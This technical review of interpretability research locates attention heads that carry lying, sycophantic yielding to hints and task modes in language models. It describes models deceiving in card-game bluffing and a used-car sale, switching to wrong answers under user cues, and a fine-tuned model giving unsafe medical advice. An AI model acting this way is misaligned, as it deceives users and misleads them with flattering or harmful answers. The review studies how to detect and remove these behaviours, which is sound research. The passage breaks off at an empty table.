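In all of these experiments, the prompt tells the model to lie. *The Point of No Return* examines four reasoning models in situations that merely reward deception, including a card game with bluffing and a used-car sale. The researchers found the sentence in the model's reasoning after which a deceptive outcome became much more likely. They patched heads throughout that sentence with activations from an honest continuation. They chose the smallest set of top-ranked heads that at least halved the sentence's probability on validation examples from the card game. These sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of the total.

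In the four other situations, the same heads lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 30.7% to 77.3%. Random heads, including ones from the same layers, mostly lowered it by less than 15%. Any foreign activation might make the original wording less likely, so the researchers also tried activations from unrelated deceptive sentences. These had a weaker effect than activations from honest sentences. The main test measures only the probability of a fixed sentence. When the researchers let one model write freely and pushed the selected heads in an honest direction for the first 50 tokens, the rate of deception fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%.

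### Four kinds of hint

Lying on request and agreeing with a user's mistake may rely partly on the same heads, since *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.93 between the head scores for the two. *Many Biases, One Circuit* asks a similar question about different kinds of hint. Its multiple-choice questions come with four types of cue toward a wrong option:

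- The user suggests an answer, as in "I think the answer is B".
- The conversation contains a fake earlier answer by the model.
- The prompt adds an irrelevant fact about the wrong option.
- A worked example shows the same question with the wrong label.

Chat-tuned models switched to the cued option on 4% to 98% of the questions they otherwise got right, depending on the model and the cue.

If each cue worked through its own heads, no small set could undo all four effects. The researchers took a fixed band of middle layers, which in Llama-3.1-8B was layers 10 to 22, and patched each head alone with its output from the prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by the number of flips each one reversed, then patched the top eight or sixteen together on other flips, with all four cues pooled. The shares of flips reversed were:

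| Model | Top 8 heads | Top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%, and random sets of sixteen at most 11%. The Llama figures are slightly too favourable because a fifth of the test flips were also used to select the heads. The strongest Llama head, 17.24, is in the same position as the main persuasion head that Sun and colleagues found in the model's predecessor.

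Eight is a convenient number of heads, not a natural size for the set. Doubling the number adds 2 points in Llama but 19 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers did not test whether any of the eight heads were unnecessary. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect is spread over more heads, and the search may also have worked less well because ranking heads by flips misses small contributions. The researchers ranked this model's heads on only two of the four cues but tested them on all four.

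The top eight could still be a mixture, with a few heads for each cue. To check this, the researchers selected heads on three cues and tested them on the fourth, in two models:

| Cue left out of the selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| Fake earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Irrelevant fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong worked example | 93% | 69% |

Random heads reversed 1% to 6% of flips on average. The top two heads in Llama and the top three in Gemma were the same in all four rounds. Each figure is based on only 32 to 40 flips, so differences of about ten points between cues mean little. Some questions also appeared under several cues, so the test questions were not always new. The gap between the selected heads and the random sets is still far too large for chance and is strong evidence that the cues share heads.

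No single head seems necessary for yielding. In four of five models, replacing the most damaging head's output with its average lowered the rate of yielding by at most 1 percentage point more than doing the same to a random head. In the fifth, OLMo-2-7B, replacing the output of head 18.19 lowered the rate from 58% to 48%, but accuracy without a cue also fell, from 100% to 83%.

### Outside multiple choice

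Patching the set has much less effect when the questions have no lettered options. On open trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief, patching reversed 15.6% of the flips in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. The best of five random sets reversed 7.1% in Gemma and 5.4% in Llama. The Llama result is 4 flips out of 56, one more than the best random set.

An intermediate test kept the options but asked for the text of the answer instead of its letter, and the cue gave the content of the wrong option. Patching reversed 20% of flips in Gemma and 15% in Llama, compared with averages of 3.7% and 0.3% for random heads. Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on choosing a letter, but some of it remains when the model answers in text.

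Patching the heads worked better in conversations where the user challenges a correct answer and the model takes it back. It reversed 75% of these retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama, while patching random heads reversed at most 3.4%. The Llama result fell short of the 50% target set in advance.

### Readers and writers

*Many Biases, One Circuit* sorts the heads into readers and writers. A reader's attention from the last token goes most often to the letter of the cued option. Patching a writer reverses many flips, but a writer's attention usually goes elsewhere. These labels suggest that readers pick up the cued letter and writers pass it on. The researchers tested this idea in Gemma-2-2b.

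They first patched three early readers, which reversed 17 of 76 flips. When they repeated the patch with three writers held at their values from the cued run, so that the writers could not respond to the change in the readers, only 1 flip reversed. This suggests that the readers act mostly through the writers, but the writers are not a dedicated route for the readers' signal, because they pass on the effects of other heads too. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and only 3 when the writers were held fixed. With a single random set for comparison, it is hard to say how much the readers' 17 reversals exceed chance.

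The reader label is doubtful because a head may attend to a letter that the model is about to choose, whether or not a cue mentions it. Even on prompts without a cue, the readers of two chat-tuned models attended most to the letter in question on 22% to 47% of the items where the model chose that letter, but on 4% of the items it answered correctly. In the three models where eight heads worked well, only one of the listed readers was among the eight.

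### Heads that predate assistant training

A common explanation for yielding to hints is that human raters like agreement, so later training rewards it. The researchers compared pretrained models with their assistant versions to see whether such training had built the heads. One comparison used Tulu-3, a series of openly documented models made by further training Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the first Tulu-3 assistant model. The assistant then yielded on 81% to 82% of the cued prompts, compared with 80% before. To check that copying weights can change behaviour, they copied the assistant's first twelve layers into the pretrained model, and the pretrained model's rate rose from 21% to 90%. The copied head weights therefore don't explain the difference between the two models, although what the heads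 receive from earlier layers could.

A second experiment trained the pretrained model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without any cues. The resulting models yielded on 86% to 94% of the prompts in chat format, at least as often as the Tulu-3 model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. The researchers then patched the eight heads they had found in Meta's own assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B into these models. The patch reversed 54% to 73% of the flips, while random heads reversed at most 3%. The separately trained assistants thus rely on many of the same heads. The simplest explanation is that they inherited these heads from the pretrained model, since 50 training steps on unrelated examples are unlikely to build the same mechanism.

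Eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question were enough, without training, to raise the pretrained model's rate from 22% to 69%. Patching the three readers and three writers reversed 53% of the resulting flips. Patching the writers alone reversed 48%, and the readers alone 2%, which is another reason to doubt that the readers pass a signal to the writers.

Later training still affects how strongly a cue works. The researchers compared models just before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option. This effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them statistically significant. To see whether attention explained the increase, they ran each model with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the first reader. As with recovery, they measured the share of the gap that the swap closed,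 but the gap was between two models instead of two prompts. For suggested answers, this share was 0.61 to 0.73 in both model families.

The first controls for this swap failed. The researchers had decided in advance that the six layers must move more than twice as much as any control set, but in Tulu-3 some random sets of layers moved 0.63 to 0.74. These sets included layer 17, which contains the strongest writer. In a second round, the researchers drew 20 random sets without that layer for each family, and all of them stayed below 0.3. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers found it after seeing the first results, on the same questions. They list the failed control among the thirteen preset rules that their results did not meet.

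The researchers also tested the idea that models yield because they are unsure. In 13 settings, they changed a model's confidence by adding a vector to its activations. Higher confidence went with less yielding in seven settings and more yielding in six. Reducing attention to the cue lowered yielding more reliably, but it also made correct cues less helpful. In Gemma-2-2b, cutting the attention weight on the cue to a tenth removed 75% of the yielding that a wrong cue added and 76% of the accuracy that a correct cue added.

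### What each design supports

The two main studies differ in almost every choice that affects how to read a set of heads:

| | Lying study | Hint study |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each head | Accuracy lost when the patch leaves it out | Flips reversed when patched alone |
| Kind of head it can miss | Heads that can replace each other | Heads that work only together |
| Tokens patched | Last 25 | Last one |
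| Direction | Both | From the uncued run to the cued run |
| Random heads | None | At most 8% of flips |

The hint study localizes the behaviour much more narrowly than the lying study, although both select a similar share of the model's heads (0.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.9% in LLaMA-2-70b-chat). Each head outputs 128 numbers per token, so patching eight heads at one token in the hint study copies 1,024 numbers, while patching 46 heads at 25 tokens in the lying study copies 147,200. The hint study's tests with random sets also show that most other sets of the same size would not work. It also gives better evidence that one set works for several prompts, because it left each cue out of the selection in turn.

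The lying study's reverse patch made an honest model lie, at least under some prompts, which shows that the copied outputs can produce the behaviour as well as stop it. The hint study's patch removes the effect of a cue, but the study did not test whether copying the eight outputs from a cued run into an uncued one would make the model choose the wrong option. That test would have taken little extra work, because it is the same patch with source and target exchanged. The lying study lacks a comparison with random sets of heads from layers 19 to 23, which would also have been easy to add.

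## Carrying a task to an unrelated prompt with averaged head outputs

In most of the patches so far, the source and target prompts contained the same question, so a copied head output could contain the answer as well as the mode. To avoid this, a researcher runs the model on many source prompts with different questions, averages each head's output over those runs, and writes the average into the model's run on a new prompt. Averaging tends to cancel whatever varies between the source prompts, such as the answers, and keeps what they share, including the mode.

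Suppose a head's $z$ has two numbers, where the first tracks honesty and the second tracks the answer, with +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". In honest runs on two true and two false statements, the outputs are (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, −1), and their average is (1, 0). With three true statements and one false one, the average is (1, 0.5), which would push every new answer toward "True". The source questions therefore need balanced answers. Averaging over $n$ prompts also shrinks details that vary at random by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 prompts reduce them to about a tenth of their original size.

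### Building a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used averaged outputs to study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. After the pairs "hot, cold" and "big, small", for instance, it gives the opposite of the next word. To find heads that carry the task itself, they took these steps:

1. For each task, run the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples, and average every head's output at the last token.
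2. Make 25 more prompts per task and shuffle the answers in their examples, so that "hot" might come with "small" and "big" with "cold".
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over all prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the highest scores.
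5. For a given task, add up the selected heads' averages. The sum is the function vector.
6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt.

The shuffled prompts keep the format and vocabulary of the correct ones and break only the link between each input and its answer, so a head that responds only to the format gets a low score.

Let $a_h(p) = W_O^h z^h(p)$ be the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream at the last token of prompt $p$. With $P_t$ for the correct prompts of task $t$, the average is

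$$\bar{a}_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

The head's score is its average indirect effect. With $U_t$ for the shuffled prompts of task $t$, $y$ for the right answer and $\mathbb{E}$ for a plain average, taken over a task's shuffled prompts and then over the tasks, it is

$$\text{AIE}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{u \in U_t} \left[ P(y \mid u,\, a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid u) \right]$$

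The function vector is the sum over the selected set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

The same heads are used for every task, but their outputs are averaged separately for each one. Scoring the 448 heads of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 18 tasks took about 200,000 patched runs. No head had a large effect alone, and the best one raised the probability of the right answer by about 5 percentage points on average.

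Together, the selected heads do much more. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French, before and after adding the function vector:

| Model | Heads | Layer where added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 9 of 28 | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 15 of 44 | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
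| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 26 of 80 | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. Results also vary between tasks. Without examples, GPT-J with the vector reached 83.2% on capital cities but only 19.7% on past tenses. Todd and colleagues chose ten heads for GPT-J because adding more helped little on most tasks, and they increased the number roughly in proportion for larger models. They did not look for redundant heads, so the sets may be larger than necessary.

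Patching every head is also slow. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) instead rank heads by how much their outputs differ from their usual outputs for the same tokens. This takes a single forward pass, and vectors from the heads chosen this way worked about as well as vectors from heads chosen by patching.

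Two results suggest that a function vector does more than make typical answers more likely, for example by raising the logits of all capital cities. The vector has almost no effect when added in roughly the last third of the layers, where a direct push on the logits would still work. Another vector built to favour the same top 100 words had an accuracy of 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the function vector.

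The vector $v$ seems to specify which operation later layers perform on the word in the prompt. It can't be a fixed step from a word to its opposite. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", then adding it twice would change nothing, so $v$ would have to be zero.

### Copying a whole layer state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect without selecting any heads. Each of their prompts has examples followed by a query word and an arrow. They ran the model on examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran it on a new query without examples and replaced the state at the arrow with the saved one, which they call a task vector. Across seven models, this kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples.

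The patch overwrites everything at the arrow, but later layers can still read the query word from its own position. Using a dummy query keeps the answer to the new query out of the copied state. A task vector can also override examples of another task in the prompt. Given a prompt of next-letter examples and a task vector for capitalising, LLaMA 7B capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

A task vector shows which layer carries the task, while a function vector also shows which heads do. The layer state contains the output of all earlier heads and MLPs, whether or not they matter for the task. Todd and colleagues also tested an averaged layer state. Adding it to GPT-J's residual stream on prompts without examples gave only 9.5% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the ten heads. This doesn't contradict the results of Hendel and colleagues, who replaced the state instead of adding to it and chose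 the layer that worked best.

### Replacing an output or adding to it

Replacing a head's output with a source average removes whatever the head was writing in the target run. Adding the average changes the residual stream by $W_O \bar{z}^{\text{src}}$ and leaves the head's own output in place. Suppose the first number in $z$ is 1 for honesty and −1 for lying, and the second is a detail of the question that later layers need. The head's output in the lying run is (−1, 0.3), and its averages over honest and lying prompts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The options are then:

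| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace with the honest average | (1, 0) |
| Add the honest average | (0, 0.3) |
| Add the honest average minus the lying average | (1, 0.3) |

Replacing the heads' outputs with an average switches the mode but erases the detail. Adding the average keeps the detail, but here the added mode signal and the prompt's own cancel. Switching the mode with an added vector is therefore harder when the prompt explicitly instructs the model to do the opposite than when it has no examples and so contains no competing task. Adding the difference between the two modes' averages switches the mode and keeps the detail, as long as the detail doesn't depend on the mode.

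The summed vector is also added at a single layer, even though the heads it comes from are in different layers. One of the ten heads in GPT-J is in layer 24, but its average output is added at layer 9 with the rest. To test whether this matters, Todd and colleagues added each head's average at that head's own layer. The results were about the same overall, but better for past tenses and worse for French.

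### Function vectors from instructions

Prompts that ask a model to be honest or to lie usually give an instruction instead of examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions as well as examples, and found that the two work through different but partly overlapping sets of heads for the same tasks. A set of heads found with a lying instruction may therefore miss some that matter when the prompt gives examples of lies.

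Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) tested two choices in building vectors from instructions in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, using 20 heads in each of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One was whether to sum the heads' average outputs and inject the total at a single layer, or inject each average at its own head's position. Injecting them separately was more accurate in every model, by up to 15.6 percentage points, and didn't require choosing an injection layer.

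The researchers also compared two ways of selecting the heads: the average indirect effect and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through the network using modified gradients. With LRP, they gave a head a high score if the trace led to its attention on the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". LRP takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt. On the same graphics card, it processed 1,542 prompts per minute in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 4.6 for the indirect effect. Across the three models, LRP was about 500 times as fast.

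LRP also raised accuracy by up to 19.4 points, but only when one set of heads was used for all tasks. When the researchers selected heads for each task separately, the two methods did about equally well. One explanation is that averaging over all tasks gives a low score to a head that matters for only a few. A search for the heads behind a single mode doesn't average over tasks, so LRP would mainly make it faster, and attribution patching offers a similar speedup. The two methods also selected mostly different heads, which is further evidence that more than one set of heads can work.

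### What stays in the average

Averaging removes only what varies between the source prompts. If they all use the same format, the format stays in the average along with the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) measured this effect in four Llama and Qwen models, using seven tasks, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. Function vectors for the same task from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal.

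The researchers then looked for heads that represent the task in the same way across formats. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts, and measured how well these similarities matched a table with 1 for pairs with the same task and 0 for all others. In every model, the five heads with the best match included none of the five with the highest indirect effects, and the two top-20 lists shared at most four heads. The researchers call the sum of the format-independent heads' outputs a concept vector.

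To compare the two kinds of vector, they used prompts that mix antonym examples with translations into French. Asked about "salty", Llama-3.1-70B normally started a French translation, and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. These were the largest changes in the probability of any token after adding each vector:

| Source of the antonym prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
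| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The bracket comes from the multiple-choice format, where answers look like "(d)". Concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats, but they barely worked on prompts with no examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors can strengthen a task already in the prompt but can't introduce one.

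The heads that represent a mode most generally may therefore not be the heads that switch it. A search by patching finds the heads that switch the mode, and their averaged outputs may carry the format of the source prompts. Averaging over several formats would dilute the format signals, but it would also dilute the task signal if each format has its own task direction. For a set of heads behind lying, a useful check is to average their outputs on true-or-false questions and inject those averages into open questions.

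### What the average loses

Averaging may remove some of the information a head passes on, because that information can vary between questions. In the hint study, several heads attend to the letter of the suggested option. If the source prompts suggest A, B, C and D equally often, the average contains no particular letter. Writing it into a new prompt might weaken the effect of a hint there, but it couldn't determine which wrong option the model chooses. Similarly, a head that pushes toward "False" for true statements and toward "True" for false ones would have an average close to zero, although it may contribute much to the lying. At least part of the lying signal survives averaging, since Yang and colleagues changed the answers of honest runs with averaged outputs from lying runs.

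Hendel and colleagues tested only fairly simple tasks with one-token answers, and they note that more complex tasks may need a more elaborate representation than a single vector.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a function vector from each prompt separately instead of averaging over prompts, working mainly with Gemma-2-2b. They also let the last token attend to only one example at a time, which gave a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors was close to the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples.

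This sum suggests why one prompt may give a poor vector. Some examples fit more than one task, such as those where the output is the same word as the input. The heads attended more to examples that fit only one task, but a prompt with few of those may still give a weaker signal. Averaging over prompts evens out such differences. A per-question patch is better when the information that varies is part of the behaviour, as it is for hints.

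### Repairing a fine-tuned model

The same kind of search can compare two models instead of two prompts. A forum report from August 2026 describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B that further training had taught to give bad medical advice. Its author ran this model and the original on the same prompts, and copied head outputs from the original into the fine-tuned model. A greedy search chose 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. The search could also have picked slices of MLPs, but it didn't keep any. Another language model, which didn't know which version had written each answer, then rated the answers to 36 new questions:

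| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The direction in the last row is the difference between the two models' average internal states. Removing it helped somewhat, but adding it to the original model did little to make its advice unsafe. On 15 questions, adding it reduced the number of safe answers from 14 to 9, while adding a random direction of the same size reduced it to 12. Only two answers were unsafe with the real direction, and one with the random direction. In multiple-choice questions, the average logit margin in favour of safe options fell from 25.1 to −0.2, so the intervention would have looked completely successful if judged by logits alone.

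The author concludes that the bad behaviour is easy to remove and hard to install. The experiments support a narrower claim, because the repair and the attempted installation used different methods. The repair replaced 17 head outputs with values computed for the same question, while the installation added one averaged vector at one layer. The author didn't try copying the outputs of those 17 heads from the fine-tuned model into the original, which might install the behaviour. In the multiple-choice test, the repair moved the margin toward safe answers by 8.0, compared with 1.5 for copying 17 random components, but it also raised the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3. Part of the effect may therefore be a general increase in the model's preference for correct options.

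## Testing whether the heads carry the mode or only the answer

In the lying study, the copied head outputs may have carried an honest mode or only the word "True", since both runs contained the same statement. The hint study has the same ambiguity, because its copied outputs may already contain the right letter by the last token. Its random-set and held-out tests show that those heads matter, but don't show whether they carry the mode or only the answer.

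### A source with a different question

We can separate the two explanations by using a different statement in the source run. Suppose that in the target run the model lies about the true statement "Paris is in France" and answers "False". In the source run it answers honestly about the false statement "Madrid is in Italy", so its answer is also "False". The patched model should answer "True" if the patch transfers honesty, and "False" if it transfers only the answer. A "True" would be strong evidence that the patch transfers honesty, because neither run produced that answer, so the patch can't have copied it.

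There is one more possibility to rule out. The heads may carry the source run's judgement that its own statement is false. The target run still has its instruction to lie, so it would turn this judgement into "True", exactly as if honesty had transferred. Campbell and colleagues could read the truth of a statement from many heads, so this could well happen. Three more sources are enough to tell the explanations apart. The target run is still lying about Paris:

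| Source run | Source answer | If honesty or lying transfers | If the answer transfers | If the judgement transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest about another true statement | True | True | True | False |
| Honest about a false statement | False | True | False | True |
| Lying about a false statement | True | False | True | True |
| Lying about another true statement | False | False | False | False |

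In the last row, the two runs agree in mode, answer and judgement. If the patched answer changes anyway, the patch is disrupting the lie or passing on something incidental, such as the topic. The test should also be repeated with false statements in the target run, where a lying model answers "True". Otherwise, a patch that only favours "True" would pass the deciding test in the second row.

Real heads may carry a mixture, so it helps to measure how far each source shifts the logit difference toward the truthful answer. Let $M$ be the shift from transferring the mode, $A$ from transferring the opposite answer, $J$ from transferring the opposite judgement, and $D$ from the disruption that any foreign activation causes. With $h$ for honest sources, $l$ for lying ones, and a subscript that tells whether the source statement has the same truth value as the target statement, the four shifts are

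$$h_{\text{same}} = M + A + D, \quad h_{\text{opp}} = M + J + D, \quad l_{\text{opp}} = A + J + D, \quad l_{\text{same}} = D$$

if the effects add up. The effect of the mode is then the average shift from honest sources minus the average shift from lying ones:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_{\text{same}} + h_{\text{opp}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(l_{\text{same}} + l_{\text{opp}})$$

If the four shifts, in the order of the equations, are 4.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, then $M = 4 - 1 = 3$, $A = 1$ and $J = 0$. A same-question patch measures $M$ and $A$ only in combination.

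With lettered options, a single patch can distinguish more outcomes. Suppose the right answer to the target question is B, but a hint makes the model choose C. The source is a different question, without a hint, whose right answer is D. If the patched model chooses B, the patch has transferred resistance to the hint. If it chooses D, the patch has copied the source's answer. If it still chooses C, the patch has failed.

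The two statements will differ in length and content, so the patch should cover only the tokens after them, which are identical in both prompts. A window of 25 tokens, as in the lying study, could reach back into the statement. If the selected heads also bring the statement's content to the later tokens, the patch replaces it with content from the wrong statement, and the model may fail to answer honestly even though the mode has transferred. Averaging over many source statements, as researchers do to build function vectors, removes much of their specific content.

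### What each control excludes

The different-question test needs several controls, because a patch can change an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the mode.

| Control | Result if the heads carry the mode | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads from the same layers | Little change | Patching any heads in these layers would work |
| A source with the same answer as the target, but in the other mode | The answer switches | The patch copies the answer |
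| A source in the target's mode, with other wording | No switch | The patch passes on wording, topic or format |
| The target's own activations | No change at all | The code stores or writes activations incorrectly |
| The same patch on unrelated tasks | Normal performance | The patch changes the model's behaviour in general |

Comparing against random heads tests whether the choice of heads matters, but it can't show whether the selected heads carry the mode, because a set that only copies the answer would still do much better than a random set. Random heads may also be too easy to beat, because their outputs often differ less between the two runs than those of the selected heads. A stricter control adds random vectors to the selected heads' outputs, each the same size as the change that the real patch makes.

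If the heads carry the mode, copying their activations from a run with a reworded honest instruction should still stop the lie, and copying from a run with a reworded lying instruction should leave it in place. If only the original honest instruction stops the lie, the heads' activations may depend on its exact wording.

Patching a run with its own activations should have no effect beyond rounding error. This check can't detect a mistake in matching positions between prompts of different lengths, because the source and target are the same prompt, so it's also worth printing a few pairs of matched tokens.

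### Necessary, readable and restorable, but not transferable

Quirke applied controls of this kind to heads that seemed to select which computation a model performs. He studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on arithmetic, comparisons of numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. For each model and type of task, he tested for four properties:

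1. Necessity: zeroing the heads lowers the probability of the right answer, and does so more than on other tasks.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the heads' outputs which type of task or operation the prompt asks for.
3. Same-prompt repair: after zeroing a head, restoring its own activations at the prompt tokens undoes the damage.
4. Cross-prompt transfer: copying a head's activations from a prompt that asks for one operation makes the model perform that operation in a prompt that asks for another.

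The first three properties were common. Counting factual questions as a sixth type of task, Quirke had 18 combinations of model and task. In 13 of them, he found five heads whose removal damaged mainly that task. Classifiers identified the type of task from these heads with 76% to 93% accuracy. But they did at least as well with random heads from the same layers, so we learn little about a particular head from being able to identify the task from it.

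For the transfer test, he paired prompts that had the same format and candidate answers but asked for opposite operations, such as the largest and the smallest of the same four numbers. A successful transfer had to raise the probability of the source operation's answer by more than the controls did, and to change which answer the model preferred. No head passed. The table shows heads for which restoring the prompt activations repaired most of the damage:

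| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired | Change in log-probability of the source operation's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126 |

In the first row, the source prompt asked for addition and the target for subtraction. The control's source prompt also asked for subtraction, so the control could not have transferred a request for addition. Yet it raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.338, more than the patch did. Wrong candidates and badly formatted answers also gained probability. Copying all five selected heads again raised the addition answer more in the control (1.600) than in the patch (1.328).

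The head is in the model's first layer, so its input contains only the tokens and their positions. It may well pass on general information about the wording, which would explain why the model depends on it and why transferring its output has such a broad effect.

In the last row, copying the Mistral head moved the margin between the source operation's answer and the right one by 0.236, while a control that kept the requested comparison the same moved it by 0.279. Copying all five Mistral heads changed the preferred answer on 9.9% of the prompts and reduced how often the right answer ranked first from 73.0% to 64.5%. A control patch from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation reduced it from 72.5% to 60.0%. A change in the model's answers therefore doesn't show that the heads carry the mode unless it is compared with a control.

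Another Qwen head, 23.12, seems to support answers in general. When Quirke zeroed it, the share of correct arithmetic answers fell by 9.2 points. Restoring its activations at the answer tokens repaired all the damage to arithmetic, while restoring them at the prompt tokens repaired only 2%. Zeroing the head also lowered the share of correct answers on another type of task by 10.0 points, which suggests that its role isn't specific to arithmetic.

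### How much a failed transfer proves

A failed transfer shows that heads don't carry the operation only if the method would have detected the operation in heads that did. Quirke therefore ran positive controls, in which a transferable signal was known to exist. In Qwen, adding a function vector to comparison prompts that didn't specify the operation raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation, adding the same vector left the success rate at 0%. The method therefore has no positive control in a real model for the harder task that the heads had failed, overriding an explicit instruction.

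He also trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. One copy stored the requested operation in a compact form at the token that named it. Adding a vector for the opposite operation at that token raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, while the best random vector reached 33%. The method can override an instruction in principle, but this result comes from one toy model, and he added the vector to the residual stream, not to head outputs.

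Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 prompts per type of task, and gives no confidence intervals for the head results. Quirke concludes that some of the four properties can occur without the others, not that the models lack a transferable signal for the operation.

He also selected heads whose removal damaged a task, which limits what his results show about modes, because such heads may do the same work whichever operation the prompt requests. A search that patches between an honest and a lying run does not select those heads. The heads it does select are therefore better candidates for carrying a mode, although they may still carry only the answer.

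In mode experiments, a same-question patch also serves as a partial positive control. If it stops the lying, it is evidently strong enough to override the instruction to lie. If a patch from a different question then has no effect at the same heads and positions, the cause is unlikely to be a weak patch. More likely, the heads carry the answer or details of the question.

### Reasoning copied from another problem

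In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (August 2026) compared same-question and different-question patches directly. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 336 heads, on 32 short arithmetic problems. The model solved 21 when it wrote out its reasoning first (a chain of thought) and 10 when it answered directly.

Patching is especially likely to copy the answer here, because the written reasoning often contains it. A source run might include "24 / 4 = 6" before it reaches "The answer is". Dura and colleagues took head outputs from every token of the reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into the direct run just after "The answer is". They grouped the results by part of speech, such as nouns or numbers, and selected the three best heads for each group. No single head had much effect. They then patched the selected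 heads together, about 12 per problem.

For the controls, they repeated the procedure with reasoning about another problem and with random numbers in place of activations. They measured recovery with the margin between the right answer's logit and that of its closest competitor. They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and at most 0.693:

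| Source of the activations | Margin recovery | Divergence from the reasoning run |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0.3865 |
| Same problem | 0.1780 | 0.2415 |
| Another problem | 0.0962 | 0.2594 |
| Random numbers | −0.0032 | 0.4018 |

Even the same-problem patch closed less than a fifth of the margin gap. Patching in activations from another problem achieved 54% of that recovery but 88% of the same-problem patch's reduction in divergence. The difference makes sense if much of what transfers is general, such as the form of the answer or the model's confidence, while support for the right number depends more on the problem. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads carry partly reusable support for reasoning.

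Their selection procedure makes this conclusion less secure. They chose a new set of heads for every problem and every condition, and used the same problem to choose the heads and to measure the effect. Even when the activations came from another problem, they could pick whichever ones happened to push the model toward this answer. The random condition also involved selection, but from far fewer options, because each head had one random vector instead of one candidate for each part of speech. A fixed set of heads, chosen on some problems and tested on others, would give a fairer comparison. Head 14.10 is an obvious candidate for that set, since it was in 21 of the 32 same-problem sets and 26 of the 32 sets for other problems when they selected by divergence.

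They also zeroed the selected heads while the model wrote its reasoning:

| Heads zeroed | Accuracy with written reasoning |
|---|---|
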